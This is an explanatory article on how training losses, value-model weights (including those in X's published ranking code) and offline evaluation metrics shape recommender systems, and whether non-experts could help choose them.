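# How Objectives and Metrics Shape Recommender Systems, and Whether Non-Experts Can Help Design Them

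## Recommender systems, their objectives and the people they affect

A recommender system is software that picks items from a large collection and ranks them for a particular person, often without that person typing a query. The items may be posts, songs, news stories, products, job adverts or other people. Social media feeds, streaming services and online shops all use recommender systems. Modern systems developed from the "collaborative filtering" programs of the 1990s, which suggested things that people with similar tastes had liked.

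A recommender system needs some definition of what makes one list better than another, so its builders choose a quantity for it to maximise and other quantities to judge it by. How much these choices shape the system's behaviour is partly an empirical question. Whether people with no training in statistics could help make them is a separate question, and Ekstrand, Razi and colleagues (2025) posed the current version of it to the field in *Recommending With, Not For*.

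### One request, from collection to screen

Large recommenders work in stages because running their most accurate model on every item for every visit would take too much computation. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Recommender Systems 101* (2025), a one-page summary for lay readers, puts the starting pool at up to billions of items. Moderation removes what the platform forbids. A fast, rough search then cuts the pool to a few hundred or a few thousand candidates, a slower model ranks them, and a final set of rules reorders the results.

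Outsiders can examine the social network X's recommender system unusually closely because the company has published much of its code. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) traced how the 2025 release handles a paying subscriber's reply when scoring it for a viewer who does not follow the author. When the viewer opens the "For You" timeline, the software gathers about 1,700 posts. Some come from accounts the viewer follows, and the rest come from about 35 sources that search beyond those accounts. Filters remove duplicates, posts the viewer has already seen and anything older than 48 hours. Other services add data about each post, its author and the viewer. A machine-learning model then estimates 15 probabilities for each remaining post, including the chances that the viewer will like it, reply to it or repost it.

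Fifteen numbers do not make an order, so the system adds them up with weights:

score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(reply) + w₃ × P(repost) + …

*How Platform Recommenders Work* (Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, 2022) calls this formula the value model, as do some platforms. Each weight sets how much one predicted action counts, and can be negative. X (2026) describes negative weights for blocking, muting and reporting in the notes to a rewritten version of its code. These weights lower a post's ranking when the model predicts that the viewer will do any of these things.

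Rules then adjust the scores. In the code that Bekavac and Mayer audited, a post from outside the viewer's network has its score multiplied by 0.75 by default, and by 0.75 again if it is a reply, so the reply in their example keeps 0.5625 of its original score. X can override those defaults in production. The rewritten version also lowers the scores of repeated posts by the same author. Rules like that exist because the ranking model scores every post separately. Without them, as Thorburn and colleagues point out, the top of a feed could fill up with posts about a single political story that makes people angry. Finally, the software applies any remaining safety filters and mixes in advertisements and other modules.

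The published code does not contain the weights X actually uses. Bekavac and Mayer found 30 weight parameters, each with a default of zero and a real value stored elsewhere. An outsider can therefore list the actions that X predicts but cannot tell which of them it rewards.

### Four places where someone chooses a quantity

The value model is the easiest of these choices to see, but an earlier one is the loss function used to train the models that make the predictions. A loss function scores how wrong a model's predictions are. The model that estimates P(like) learned from records of past behaviour by adjusting its parameters to make this score as small as possible. *Recommender Systems* (2023), a primer on the field, describes several loss functions. Squared error measures the squared difference between predicted and actual ratings. Cross-entropy suits yes-or-no outcomes and penalises confident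 mistakes heavily. A pairwise loss counts the pairs of items that the model puts in the wrong order. Squared error penalises a bad guess about a film the user would hate as much as an equally bad guess about a favourite, while the pairwise loss depends only on the order of the items.

According to Thorburn and colleagues, most platforms design their predictors only for accuracy and decide what is valuable when they set the weights. An engineer can therefore spend months improving the estimate of P(reply) without anyone asking whether more replies would be good.

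Developers also need to choose between versions of a system before any user sees them. They use offline evaluation, which tests each version on recorded data, typically by hiding part of the record and checking how well the version's lists recover it. The number they compare is the offline metric. Precision, for instance, is the share of recommended items that the user chose. Another common metric, nDCG (normalised discounted cumulative gain), gives more weight to chosen items near the top of the list. Developers also use metrics to tune the system. *Revealing the Hidden Impact of Top-N Metrics on Optimization in Recommender Systems* (Wegmeth, Vente and Purucker, 2024) describes the standard practice of searching through a model's settings for the combination that scores best on a target metric. Some algorithms train directly on the final metric or an approximation of it, while others train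 on a loss that differs from the metric.

The remaining choice is the online metric used to judge A/B tests, live experiments that assign users at random to two versions and compare the results. According to an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, social media companies tune their feeds to maximise outcomes such as session length, engagement and return visits per day, because these metrics represent the attention that the companies sell to advertisers. Several online metrics usually matter at once, and a change may improve one but hurt another. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2024), some of whose authors worked at Meta, Google and Spotify, describes how people inside the company then negotiate over whether the gain justifies the loss. After a launch, they may set a "guardrail", a limit on how far later changes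 may reduce the new metric.

The choices are connected. Thorburn and colleagues note that some companies let an algorithm pick the weights in the value model to raise one overriding metric, such as the number of users who keep coming back. Whoever chose that metric has then indirectly set the weights too. This is presumably the kind of thing Stray and colleagues mean when they say the people who define metrics have "considerable influence" over what a recommender ends up doing.

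### Who designs, and who lives with the result

In the design cycle that Ekstrand and colleagues regard as typical, designers first identify an opportunity, which may come from their own experience, user research, or a marketing, contractual or legal need. They try out versions of the idea on existing data and may show a prototype to a small group of users. Then they test it live, mostly by measuring clicks, time spent or purchases and sometimes with surveys, and use the results in the next round.

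Users take part in this cycle mainly as test subjects. They evaluate other people's ideas, often only by having their clicks counted in an A/B test. The designers also decide what form the feedback can take. A listener can skip a song, and the system will record the skip, but she has no button for saying that skips are a poor guide to what she wants from music.

Users are also only one group with a stake in a recommender system. *De-centering the (Traditional) User* (Burke, Adomavicius and colleagues, 2025) sorts stakeholders by their position relative to the system and illustrates most of the positions with a hypothetical music service.

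| Position | In music streaming | Some of their goals | Possible measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upstream | Artist or songwriter | Income, recognition | Royalties, exposure, playlist inclusion |
| Provider | Record label | Income, market development | Revenue, exposure, consumption trends |
| System | Streaming service | Income, customer loyalty | Revenue, customer retention |
| Consumer | Listener | Enjoyment, wellbeing | Ratings, reviews, sharing |
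| Downstream | Concert venue | Income, schedule planning | Ticket sales, concertgoer feedback |

Who fills each role depends on the application. A performing artist who puts music on the service directly is a provider, as is a host on Airbnb or a seller on eBay. Abdollahpouri (2020) gives the last two examples in *Popularity Bias in Recommendation* and observes that platforms often own none of the things they recommend. When a system suggests children's books to teachers, the teachers are the consumers and the children are downstream. Burke and colleagues add third parties who never use the system, such as a government agency that polices discrimination in hiring. Ekstrand and colleagues include both the developers and "subjects", the people an item is about. For example, a community in the news has an interest in which reports about it spread, whether or not its members read them.

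These interests conflict in ordinary situations. A streaming service might earn more by favouring popular songs, and lesser-known artists would then lose the visibility they need to build an audience. Calling everybody a "stakeholder" can hide how unequal the parties are, since a streaming company can change the code and a songwriter cannot. Ekstrand and colleagues acknowledge this drawback but keep the word because it is familiar.

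Their remedy comes from participatory design, a tradition that began in the Scandinavian labour movement, where early projects helped trade unions give workers a say over the technology they used. Ekstrand and colleagues place the involvement of affected people on a scale with four levels:

- **Consultation:** designers informally ask people for opinions or preferences.
- **Involvement:** people get more substantial opportunities to contribute to decisions.
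- **Participation:** people guide the design process and may even set its agenda.
- **Co-production:** people have an equal say over the project's goals and outcomes.

Co-design, as they use the term, typically reaches the level of participation, and participatory design in its full political sense usually reaches co-production. Much work under either label reaches neither level. A single workshop where people comment on something the designers have already made reaches only involvement.

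### Two versions of the claim about objectives

Ekstrand and colleagues' argument applies most strongly to systems meant to do social good, such as saving energy or widening access to loans. If the designers alone decide what counts as good, they build the system around their own idea of it and then evaluate the system by that same idea. The people who will experience the benefits and harms should therefore help design the system, including what data to use, where recommendations appear, which items qualify, how the interface works and who may opt out.

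The last entry on that list is objectives and evaluation. The paper describes a recommender model's behaviour as "driven in large part by the designs of its objective functions" and by the evaluations designers use to assess and optimise it. An objective function is the quantity that a recommender is built to maximise or minimise, so the term covers both the training loss and the value model.

Ekstrand and colleagues list objectives alongside other items without ranking them, so they do not claim that objectives and metrics matter more than any other design decision. Their sentence also concerns only the model's behaviour, which is narrower than a whole platform's effect on its users. Their argument does not need the stronger claim, because if objectives have a large influence, that is reason enough to ask who chooses them, even if the interface matters just as much.

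One way to test the modest version is to hold the data, the model, the candidates and the interface fixed, change the objective, and see whether people's feeds change appreciably. The claim could fail this test if the posts a viewer is likely to like are nearly always the ones she is likely to share and reply to. Almost any set of positive weights would then produce the same order, so the choice of weights would matter very little.

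The stronger version requires a much harder comparison. Narayanan, in *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023), divides platform design into algorithms, the user interface and policies such as content moderation, and argues that the effects people worry about emerge from design and user behaviour together. A study would have to vary the objective and each rival cause, and measure the results on the same outcome. The changes would also need to be of comparable size, and it is not obvious whether, for example, doubling the weight on replies is a bigger or smaller change than hiding the count of likes. Some rival causes also take effect before the objective is applied. In the X code that Bekavac and Mayer examined, no choice of weights can bring back a post that the 48-hour filter has dropped.

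Partial comparisons do exist. According to slides from an introductory machine-learning course at the University of Toronto, the data and the objective function are at least as important to consider as the learning algorithm. This places the objective level with or above the algorithm but does not rank it against the data, and it is a teacher's judgment, not a measurement. *AutoLossGen* (2022), a study of automatically generated loss functions, reports measured comparisons. With the same basic model, hinge loss beat the other hand-designed losses on a dataset called Electronics, while focal loss did best on a set of film ratings. If the best loss depends on the data and the model, there may be no single ranking of design decisions, at least for predictive accuracy. These results have no bearing on value models or on what happens to users.

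Companies use online metrics to decide which interfaces and candidate sources to keep, so crediting the metrics with everything that survives an A/B test would make the stronger version trivially true. A fair comparison has to attribute the effects of an interface change to the interface, even when a metric selected that change.

### The difficulty of sharing the choice

Even if affected people have good reason to want a say in the metrics, it is unclear whether they could use it. Ekstrand and colleagues write that metrics and evaluation set-ups are "complex, mathematically nuanced, and statistical (and sometimes directly stochastic)", where "stochastic" means involving chance by design. Even experienced recommender designers can find these metrics and set-ups hard to interpret. A participatory team would bring together people who know a great deal about teaching, songwriting or running a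 small business, but rarely know anything about recommender systems.

The role that Ekstrand and colleagues propose for non-experts is demanding. Participants would design and validate metrics, review the data behind an evaluation, help plan live tests and judge from the results whether the system does what the team agreed it should. Some parts of this work require no mathematics. Anyone can see that an item is inappropriate, a list feels repetitive or a control is confusing. But nobody can judge other properties, such as whether a system gives content providers equal opportunity, from a single list, or even from many lists made for one user.

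Ekstrand and colleagues say that most of the work of adapting participatory methods to recommenders remains to be done. They expect it to start with small systems built for narrow purposes, because no group of manageable size could represent the users of a global platform. The research they call for includes evaluation techniques, metrics and ways of reporting results that would let non-experts "meaningfully assess" how a recommender performs.

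## How a training objective and a set of weights produce a ranking

A feed like X's uses two kinds of objective function, a loss function during training and then a value model each time somebody opens the app. Both are short formulas, and a few made-up numbers can show how they behave.

### Three training losses

A film service that collects star ratings can train its model with squared error:

loss = (r − r̂)²

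Here r is the rating the user gave and r̂ is the rating the model predicted. A two-star error adds four times as much to the loss as a one-star error, so training mainly reduces large errors. When the rating is uncertain, the prediction with the lowest expected loss is the average. Suppose half of the people with a certain viewing history give a film five stars and the other half give it one. The best prediction is three stars, the same as for a film that all of them give three stars. A service that ranks by predicted rating would rank the two films equally, although someone hoping to find a new favourite should try the first.

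Platforms usually have far more records of clicks and replies than of ratings. For something that either happens or does not, the standard loss is cross-entropy:

loss = −[y × log(p) + (1 − y) × log(1 − p)]

The outcome y is 1 if the viewer replied and 0 if she did not, and p is the predicted probability of a reply. If she replied, the loss is 0.11 for a model that predicted 90%, 0.69 for one that predicted 50%, and 4.61 for one that predicted 1%. Over many cases, the loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the real frequencies. If 8 in 100 viewers reply in a given situation, the best p is 0.08. A related version, softmax cross-entropy, is used when the user chooses one item from a whole catalogue. It converts the model's scores for all the items into probabilities that add up to one, and penalises the model for giving a low probability to the item the user chose.

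The third approach drops ratings and probabilities and works on order alone. In Bayesian personalised ranking, or BPR, the aim is for "positive" items, which the user interacted with, to rank above "negative" ones, as *Correct and Weight* (2026) describes it. Training repeatedly takes one item of each kind, i and j, and compares their scores:

loss = −log σ(sᵢ − sⱼ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

The loss is 0.13 if the chosen item scores two points higher than the other, 0.69 if the two are level, and 2.13 if the chosen item scores two points lower. Because the loss depends only on the gap, adding 100 to every score would change nothing, so a BPR score can't be read as a probability. BPR scores work for producing a single list, but they are awkward for a value model, which has to add a prediction about likes to a prediction about replies and so needs both on a common scale.

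BPR also assumes that the user likes item j less than the item she interacted with, which is doubtful because she may have ignored j only because she never saw it. All three losses use recorded behavior as the correct answer, so a reply gives y = 1 whether it thanks the author or insults them.

### One set of predictions, two orders

Suppose the trained model predicts the following probabilities for three posts, and the platform can choose between two sets of weights. The weights apply to likes, replies and shares, in that order.

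| Post | P(like) | P(reply) | P(share) | Score with weights 1, 15, 5 | Score with weights 1, 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 1.30 | 0.14 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.55 | 0.23 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.45 | 0.15 |

With the first set, post A scores 1 × 0.05 + 15 × 0.08 + 5 × 0.01 = 1.30 and leads easily. Replies supply 1.20 of that total. With equal weights, B comes first and A comes last. The predictions are the same in both cases, so a test of the model's accuracy would give the same result.

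Not every change of weights reorders the list, though. A and B have the same chance of a share, so only likes and replies separate them. A is ahead by 0.06 on replies and B by 0.15 on likes, so A beats B whenever a reply counts for more than 2.5 likes. Even cutting the reply weight from 15 to 5 would leave A at the top. Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number wouldn't change the order either, because only their ratios affect it. In a real feed, new weights can reorder posts only where there are trade-offs like the one between A and B.

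Prediction errors can have the same effect as an unintended change to the weights. If the model overestimates every chance of a reply by a factor of two, the feed is ranked exactly as if someone had doubled the reply weight.

*Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) describes the predictions as forecasts and the weights as the platform's judgment of what each reaction is worth. Non-experts might be able to help set the weights, because judging what a reaction is worth does not obviously require statistics, but the weights that platforms have published make this less certain.

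### The weights that platforms have published

Facebook made the best-known change of this kind in January 2018, when it announced that its News Feed would favour "meaningful social interactions". Comments and other exchanges between people came to count for much more than likes. Facebook did not publish the weights, but they became public after a former employee leaked internal documents in 2021.

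Twitter went further in March 2023 by releasing much of its recommendation code. The company said that outsiders could now work out, with reasonable accuracy, what users would probably see. CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, objected in *What Can We Learn from Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?* that key parameters and model weights were missing or abstracted. However, a README file in a companion repository listed the value model's weights. According to Li and Gao, they were 13.5 for a reply, 1 for a retweet and 0.5 for a like, so a reply was worth 27 likes. Bekavac and Mayer cite figures that made a reply worth 150 likes if the post's author engaged with it. A predicted report had a weight of about −369, according to helloai in *X just open-sourced its algorithm again. This time it's one model*.

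Later releases were less open about the weights. Bekavac and Mayer sort the parts of the 2025 code into four classes by how much outsiders can learn from them. Some parts are fully inspectable. Others are "parameter-dependent", which means an auditor can see what the code does but not how strongly. In the other two classes, the public code only calls a hidden service or mentions a component by name. They found 13 places where running code depends on something missing from the release, and the parts that filter and rank posts were mostly in the two least inspectable classes. When X published its rewritten system in January 2026, the Cornell computer scientist John Thickstun called the release "redacted" in Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). Another release in May also left out the weights.

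X included them on 13 August 2026. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report on the release, gives these values. The last column shows each value divided by the weight for a like.

| Predicted action | Weight | Relative to a like |
|---|---|---|
| Share by copying the link | 20 | 40 |
| Reply, quote, or share by direct message | 5 | 10 |
| Follow the author | 4 | 8 |
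| Ordinary share | 2 | 4 |
| Repost | 1 | 2 |
| Like | 0.5 | 1 |
| Click on the post | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Click on an external link | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Open a photo or video | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| Block the author | −31.2 | −62.4 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 | −86.4 |
| Mute the author | −58.8 | −117.6 |
| Report | −234 | −468 |

If "share" means copying the link, these weights would put post C first with 0.90, ahead of A with 0.63 and B with 0.40. Each post comes first under one of the three sets of weights.

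Readers of the code soon misunderstood the last row. A claim spread that one report cancels out 468 likes, and Social Media Today described the positive weights as points "per action". The next day, X's developers explained that the weights multiply the probability that a given viewer will do something, not the number of people who have already done it. A report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like, so it needs a huge weight to have any influence. If a viewer has a 5% chance of liking a post and a 0.005% chance of reporting it, the like adds 0.025 to the score and the report subtracts only about 0.012.

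Small weights can mislead in the same way. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's AI-assisted reading of the August code, found a weight of 0.004 for each second the viewer is predicted to spend on a post. If the prediction enters the formula in plain seconds, half a minute would add 0.12, nearly five times as much as the 5% chance of a like. JOPR warns that the real contribution depends on how the model scales its predictions.

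A weight is therefore only partly a statement of value. It also corrects for how rare the action is and for the units of the prediction, and the published number doesn't show how much each of these contributes. Nobody asked to compare the harm of a report with the benefit of a like would come up with 468. An outsider also can't conclude that X values copied links forty times as highly as likes. To work out each action's real influence, they would need to know the typical size of the predictions and how much they vary from post to post. An action with a large weight but nearly the same probability for every post would hardly affect the order.

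The August code makes several adjustments to the weighted sum before producing the final ranking, and JOPR sets them out in order. Posts whose negative terms outweigh the positive ones drop into a narrow band just above zero. One little-seen post from a small account may move up to around 15th or 16th place. An author's second post in the feed keeps 62.5% of its score and the third keeps 43.75%, with a minimum of 25% however many posts the author has. The 0.75 multiplier for posts from strangers also applies to replies and reposts from accounts the viewer follows. The last step spreads out posts that are too similar. These rules can change the order of posts with close scores. If post C were its author's second post in the feed, its score would fall from 0.90 to 0.56 and A would overtake it.

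The weights also vary between posts. When the viewer and the author follow each other, the reply weight for an original post rises from 5 to 20. Post A would then score 1.83. Mick, in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a December 2026 thread on the latest code, reports that X now labels posts that fish for replies, and that the label removes predicted replies from their ranking. Without that term, post A would fall to 0.23 and come last. Mick could not confirm that the rule is live, because one switch is missing from the public code.

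Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* noted in 2023 that platforms adjust their weights often and that Twitter had already updated its file once since the release. By Mick's account, which also relies on an AI model to read the code, the weight for "not interested" moved from −43.2 in August 2026 to −55.72 in December. Mick presents this as a harsher penalty, and it is harsher relative to a report, whose weight stayed at −234. Relative to a like, the penalty became milder, falling from 86 times the size of a like's weight to 79 times, because the weight for a like rose from 0.5 to 0.708 over the same period. Anyone reviewing a change to one weight therefore has to look at all the others too.

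Even this unusually full release leaves gaps. It includes the code that trains and runs the prediction model, and Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* reports that X's vice president of product, Keith Coleman, told TechCrunch that outsiders can run some of the systems themselves. But the release comes with synthetic data instead of real viewers' records, so outsiders can reproduce the formula but not any particular person's feed. Some parameters also differ between experimental groups. And as Bekavac and Mayer point out about code releases in general, outsiders cannot confirm that the published code is the code that runs.

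Coleman also said that X's engineers would consider code changes submitted by the public, but this offers little to a user who thinks replies count for too much and cannot edit the code.

### Adding up is also a choice

A weighted sum lets any action make up for any other, so enough predicted likes can replace a missing reply whatever the weights are. Li and Gao call this "engagement fungibility" and argue that it helps misinformation spread. They class likes and retweets as fast reactions, which take one click, and replies and quotes as slow ones, which take some thought. In a collection of posts about the 2024 US election, they compared posts with the same total engagement. Replies made up 33% of the engagement on posts that linked to low-credibility sites and 46% on posts that linked to high-credibility ones. Posts linking to low-credibility sites would do worse if slow reactions were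 required, but under a weighted sum their likes and retweets can compensate.

To test the idea, Li and Gao rebuilt the 2023 algorithm and ran it in a simulation calibrated to those posts. Changing the weights did little to close the gap in exposure between low- and high-credibility posts, and sometimes widened it. Adding a gate that reduces a post's score if its predicted slow reactions fall below a threshold did narrow the gap. In the simulation, the gate did not reduce engagement, and the result held up in 46 robustness checks.

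Adding a gate to the formula can change the ranking of the three posts even when the weights stay the same. With equal weights, B came first. If the gate halves the score of any post with less than a 5% chance of a reply, B falls from 0.23 to 0.12 and C from 0.15 to 0.08, while A keeps its 0.14 and moves into first place.

Because this is a simulation, it shows how the rebuilt algorithm would behave only if real people acted like the simulated users. The sorting into fast and slow reactions is also debatable, since a reply can be a two-word insult and someone may think hard before reposting an article. Still, the result is a useful warning for anyone who wants to let users or the public set the weights. If the formula has to be a sum, people can choose every weight and still be unable to express a simple rule such as "don't promote a post just because it's easy to like".

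### The loss function against the model

The other candidate for the most important decision is the architecture, the internal structure of the model that makes the predictions. Researchers have long competed to invent better architectures. A fair comparison has to change either the loss or the architecture while holding the other fixed, but many comparisons have changed both at once.

The clearest example involves SASRec and BERT4Rec, two models that predict a user's next item from earlier ones. Both use transformers, the type of neural network behind chatbots. SASRec reads the sequence of items in one direction and predicts what follows. BERT4Rec reads it in both directions and fills in items hidden during training. *A Systematic Review and Replicability Study of BERT4Rec for Sequential Recommendation* (2022) recounts that the original BERT4Rec paper reported beating SASRec on four datasets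 and six metrics.

The two models also had different losses. BERT4Rec used softmax cross-entropy, which compares the right item with everything else in the catalogue. SASRec used binary cross-entropy with one randomly chosen wrong item for each right one. *Turning Dross Into Gold Loss* (Klenitskiy and Vasilev, 2023) therefore trained SASRec with BERT4Rec's loss. SASRec then performed better than BERT4Rec and trained much faster.

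*gSASRec* (2023) found that SASRec and BERT4Rec performed about equally well once its experiments controlled for the sampling of wrong items. The two studies differ on whether SASRec is ahead or level, but BERT4Rec's advantage disappears in both, so that advantage probably came from the training and not from reading in both directions. *gSASRec* attributes SASRec's original handicap to overconfidence. A model that sees one wrong item for every right one learns that about half of all items are right, when almost none are, so its probabilities are far too high. This also matters for value models, which multiply those probabilities by weights.

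A third comparison is weaker evidence about architecture. In *Improving Sequential Recommendation Models with an Enhanced Loss Function* (2023), SASRec beat BERT4Rec on datasets of films and beauty products after being trained with a new loss. The new loss was evidently enough to put SASRec ahead, but since only SASRec used it, the result cannot show which architecture is better.

Later comparisons confirm that the choice of loss affects accuracy but do not identify a single best one. *NDCG-Consistent Softmax Approximation with Accelerated Convergence* (2025) compared its new loss with existing methods, using nDCG to measure accuracy. On the film dataset MovieLens, BPR scored 0.212, ordinary cross-entropy 0.223 and a sampled version of softmax 0.238. On a dataset of electronics purchases, BPR narrowly beat sampled softmax, 0.0154 to 0.0152, and cross-entropy scored 0.0126. WRMF, an older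 method that uses a weighted form of squared error, beat all three on both datasets. WRMF also has its own training procedure, so its loss may not explain all of its advantage.

Loss and model are hard to separate for other reasons too. *Correct and Weight* tuned each loss carefully before comparing them, but it computed scores with a dot product for BPR and cosine similarity for softmax. Strictly speaking, it compared combinations of loss and scoring method. Computation also limits the choice of loss. *gSASRec* argues that services with very large catalogues have to sample wrong items, because comparing the right item with every other item would take too much computation. These services therefore can't use the full form of the loss that improved SASRec so much. Klenitskiy and Vasilev propose sampling more wrong items as a compromise.

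Besides loss and architecture, a recommender's reported performance may also depend on how carefully researchers set up the models they compare. Bekavac and Mayer cite a replication study that managed to reproduce 12 neural recommenders from leading conferences between 2015 and 2018. Simple older methods outperformed 11 of them. In other work they cite, results changed materially depending on which third-party version of the same baseline the researchers used. Much of the apparent progress in architecture may have come from comparisons with weak baselines, and new losses could look better than they are for the same reason.

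The loss can matter as much as the architecture for predictive accuracy, and it explains at least one well-known result that people had credited to the architecture. These comparisons don't show that the loss matters most, because they leave out other factors, such as the choice of data.

These studies also provide very little evidence about social effects. Each scored its models on how well they recovered items that people had chosen, and none observed what happened to people who used the recommendations. Two models with the same accuracy could still recommend quite different things. More importantly, all these losses reward the model for predicting the recorded choice. If someone's history consists of twenty angry posts, BPR, cross-entropy and softmax will all train the model to predict another angry post.

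## How evaluation metrics decide which version of a recommender is kept

Developers usually train many versions of a model, each by minimising a loss, and keep the one that scores best on some metric. This selection amounts to a second round of optimisation. If a team trains 200 versions with cross-entropy and keeps the one with the highest nDCG, nDCG has shaped the product even though it isn't in the training code.

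A team can only use metrics to choose among versions that have been built. If one version scores best on every metric, the choice of metric makes no difference. But common metrics can rank the same two models differently, even for the same users.

### Splitting the data and choosing the settings

For an offline evaluation, developers usually divide the recorded data into three parts. They train the model on the first, use the second (the validation set) to choose settings such as the number of training rounds, and keep the third (the test set) for the final comparison. At a company, the versions that do well offline may go on to a live test, and users never see the others.

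How developers split the record into training and test data affects the result. With a random split, a model can train on someone's purchases from March and then be tested on her purchases from January, so it has used later data to predict earlier behavior. Splitting by date avoids this. In another common method, leave-one-out, developers hide one item per user and check where the model ranks it.

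How researchers filter a dataset also affects evaluation results. They often drop users who have few recorded actions. According to earlier work cited in *On the Convergent Validity of Offline Evaluation Designs for Recommender Systems* (Parajuli, Vaez Barenji and Ekstrand, 2026), this can remove a large share of users and make the results look better, because algorithms do worse on the users who are removed. *SplitLight* (Klenitskiy, Frolov and Vasilev, 2026), which introduces a tool for inspecting datasets and splits, warns that seemingly minor decisions of this kind can substantially reorder a ranking of models.

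### Hit rate, reciprocal rank and nDCG

Suppose developers hide one item per user and the model puts it in position r. Krichene and Rendle, in *On Sampled Metrics for Item Recommendation (Extended Abstract)*, a summary of their 2020 paper, give the formulas for this simple case:

- Hit rate at 10 is 1 if r is 10 or less, and 0 otherwise.
- Reciprocal rank is 1/r, so second place scores 0.5 and fifth place 0.2. Its average over all users is the mean reciprocal rank.
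- nDCG is 1/log₂(r + 1), so second place scores 0.63 and fifth place 0.39.

Developers average each metric over the test users. The table compares two imaginary systems. An item outside the top ten scores zero on all three metrics.

| | System X | System Y |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the hidden item | First for 50% of users, outside the top ten for the rest | Fifth for 80% of users, outside the top ten for the rest |
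| Hit rate at 10 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Mean reciprocal rank | 0.50 | 0.80 × 0.20 = 0.16 |
| nDCG | 0.50 | 0.80 × 0.39 = 0.31 |

A team keeps System Y if it uses hit rate and System X if it uses either of the other metrics. The better choice depends on the product. X suits a speaker that plays one song on request, because the first item has to be right. Y may be better for a page that shows ten films at once, since X leaves half of the people with nothing they wanted.

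Reciprocal rank and nDCG can also disagree. If Y moved the hidden item up from fifth place to second, its nDCG would rise to 0.505, just above X's, while its mean reciprocal rank would be 0.40, still below X's. The two formulas differ only in how quickly an item loses value as it moves down the list. Non-experts can discuss whether it's better to be exactly right for half the users or roughly right for four-fifths of them, but they would find it much harder to say whether second place should be worth 0.5 or 0.63.

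Different metrics can also rank real models differently. Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019), in *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, compared a neural network called Mult-VAE with SLIM, an older linear method, on film ratings from Netflix. After they tuned SLIM for nDCG, it scored slightly higher than Mult-VAE on nDCG for the top 20 films (0.247 to 0.245). Mult-VAE scored higher (0.548 to 0.529) on recall for the top 100, which measures how many of the hidden films appear in the list. They also found that researchers often picked metrics and list lengths with no justification except that others had used them before.

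### How offline comparisons mislead

Even a well-chosen metric can be misleading if researchers take shortcuts in computing it. To save computation, many have ranked the hidden item against a small random sample instead of the whole catalogue. Krichene and Rendle show that this can reverse the result, using an example with 10,000 items and five test cases. Recommender A ranks the hidden item 100th every time. Recommender C ranks it second once and between 212th and 5,342nd in the other four cases. On the full catalogue, C has the higher mean reciprocal rank, 0.101 compared with 0.010 for A. When the hidden item is ranked against 99 random items instead, A scores higher, 0.630 compared with 0.325 for C.

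This happens because only 99 of the 9,999 other items rank above A's hidden item. A random sample of 99 will contain about one of them on average, so the hidden item usually comes first or second in the sample. A position that few users would scroll to then looks like a near-perfect recommendation. Repeating the test with new samples doesn't help, because the error is systematic. In an experiment with real algorithms and film ratings, Krichene and Rendle found that sampled versions of recall, nDCG and average precision would have ranked the worst recommender as the best. They advise researchers to avoid sampling or, if they must sample, to convert the position back to the scale of the full catalogue first.

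A more basic problem is that the recorded data shows only what people did with the items they came across. Suppose two songs would please equally many listeners, but the service has shown one of them ten times as often. That song will be the hidden item about ten times as often, so a model that favours it will score higher. *Agreement and Disagreement between True and False-Positive Metrics in Recommender Systems Evaluation* (Mena-Maldonado, Cañamares and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes metrics that count successful recommendations from metrics that count bad ones. The first kind rewards a system for recommending popular items, and the second penalises it for doing so.

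Said, Pera and Ekstrand (2025), in *We're Still Doing It (All) Wrong*, point out that these tests score a model on whether it finds what the user has already found. If it suggests a better film that the user never came across, the test counts this as a miss. Statistical corrections can adjust for which items the previous recommender showed most, but they can't give correct credit for a good item the user never saw.

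One way to find out how much this matters is to ask people about items they would not have come across. Parajuli and colleagues used two datasets that approximate this. In one, 51 users of the film site MovieLens said how interested they were in films that several algorithms had suggested. The other, KuaiRec, covers 1,411 people who each watched nearly all of 3,327 short videos. Parajuli and colleagues trained 45 models in various configurations and ranked them twice, once on ordinary recorded data and once on the fuller feedback. They compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones.

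On MovieLens, the agreement was weak. The best ordinary test reached a τ of 0.29 with the ranking based on how well each model's top ten films matched what people were very interested in. Leaving ties aside, the two rankings agreed on about 65% of pairs of models, compared with 50% by chance. The model that did best on the users' own judgments came 40th in that ordinary test and no higher than 23rd in any other, so a team that relied on the ordinary test would have discarded it. On KuaiRec, every version of the ordinary test gave a negative τ, from −0.17 to −0.59, so picking the lower-scoring of two models would have worked better than picking the higher-scoring one.

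The KuaiRec result may be partly an artefact. The researchers treated the share of a video that someone watched as a star rating, which may have put some models at a disadvantage in the ordinary test, and they could not split the data by date. The MovieLens judgments come from only 51 people. The study still gives a better reference point for the argument about sampling than a full ranking on biased data, which could itself be wrong. Full ranking mostly did better than uniform random sampling. Sampling popular items more often helped slightly with the top ten, raising the best τ from 0.26 to 0.29, but did much worse than full ranking when the target was the top 100.

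### What the winner had to beat

A new model can also score best because the methods it was compared with were poorly tuned. Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach found 18 neural recommenders presented at four leading conferences between 2015 and 2018, and could reproduce the results of seven. Simple methods, once properly tuned, often beat six of those seven. *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues, 2019) later extended the check to 12 methods, and the previous section describes the result.

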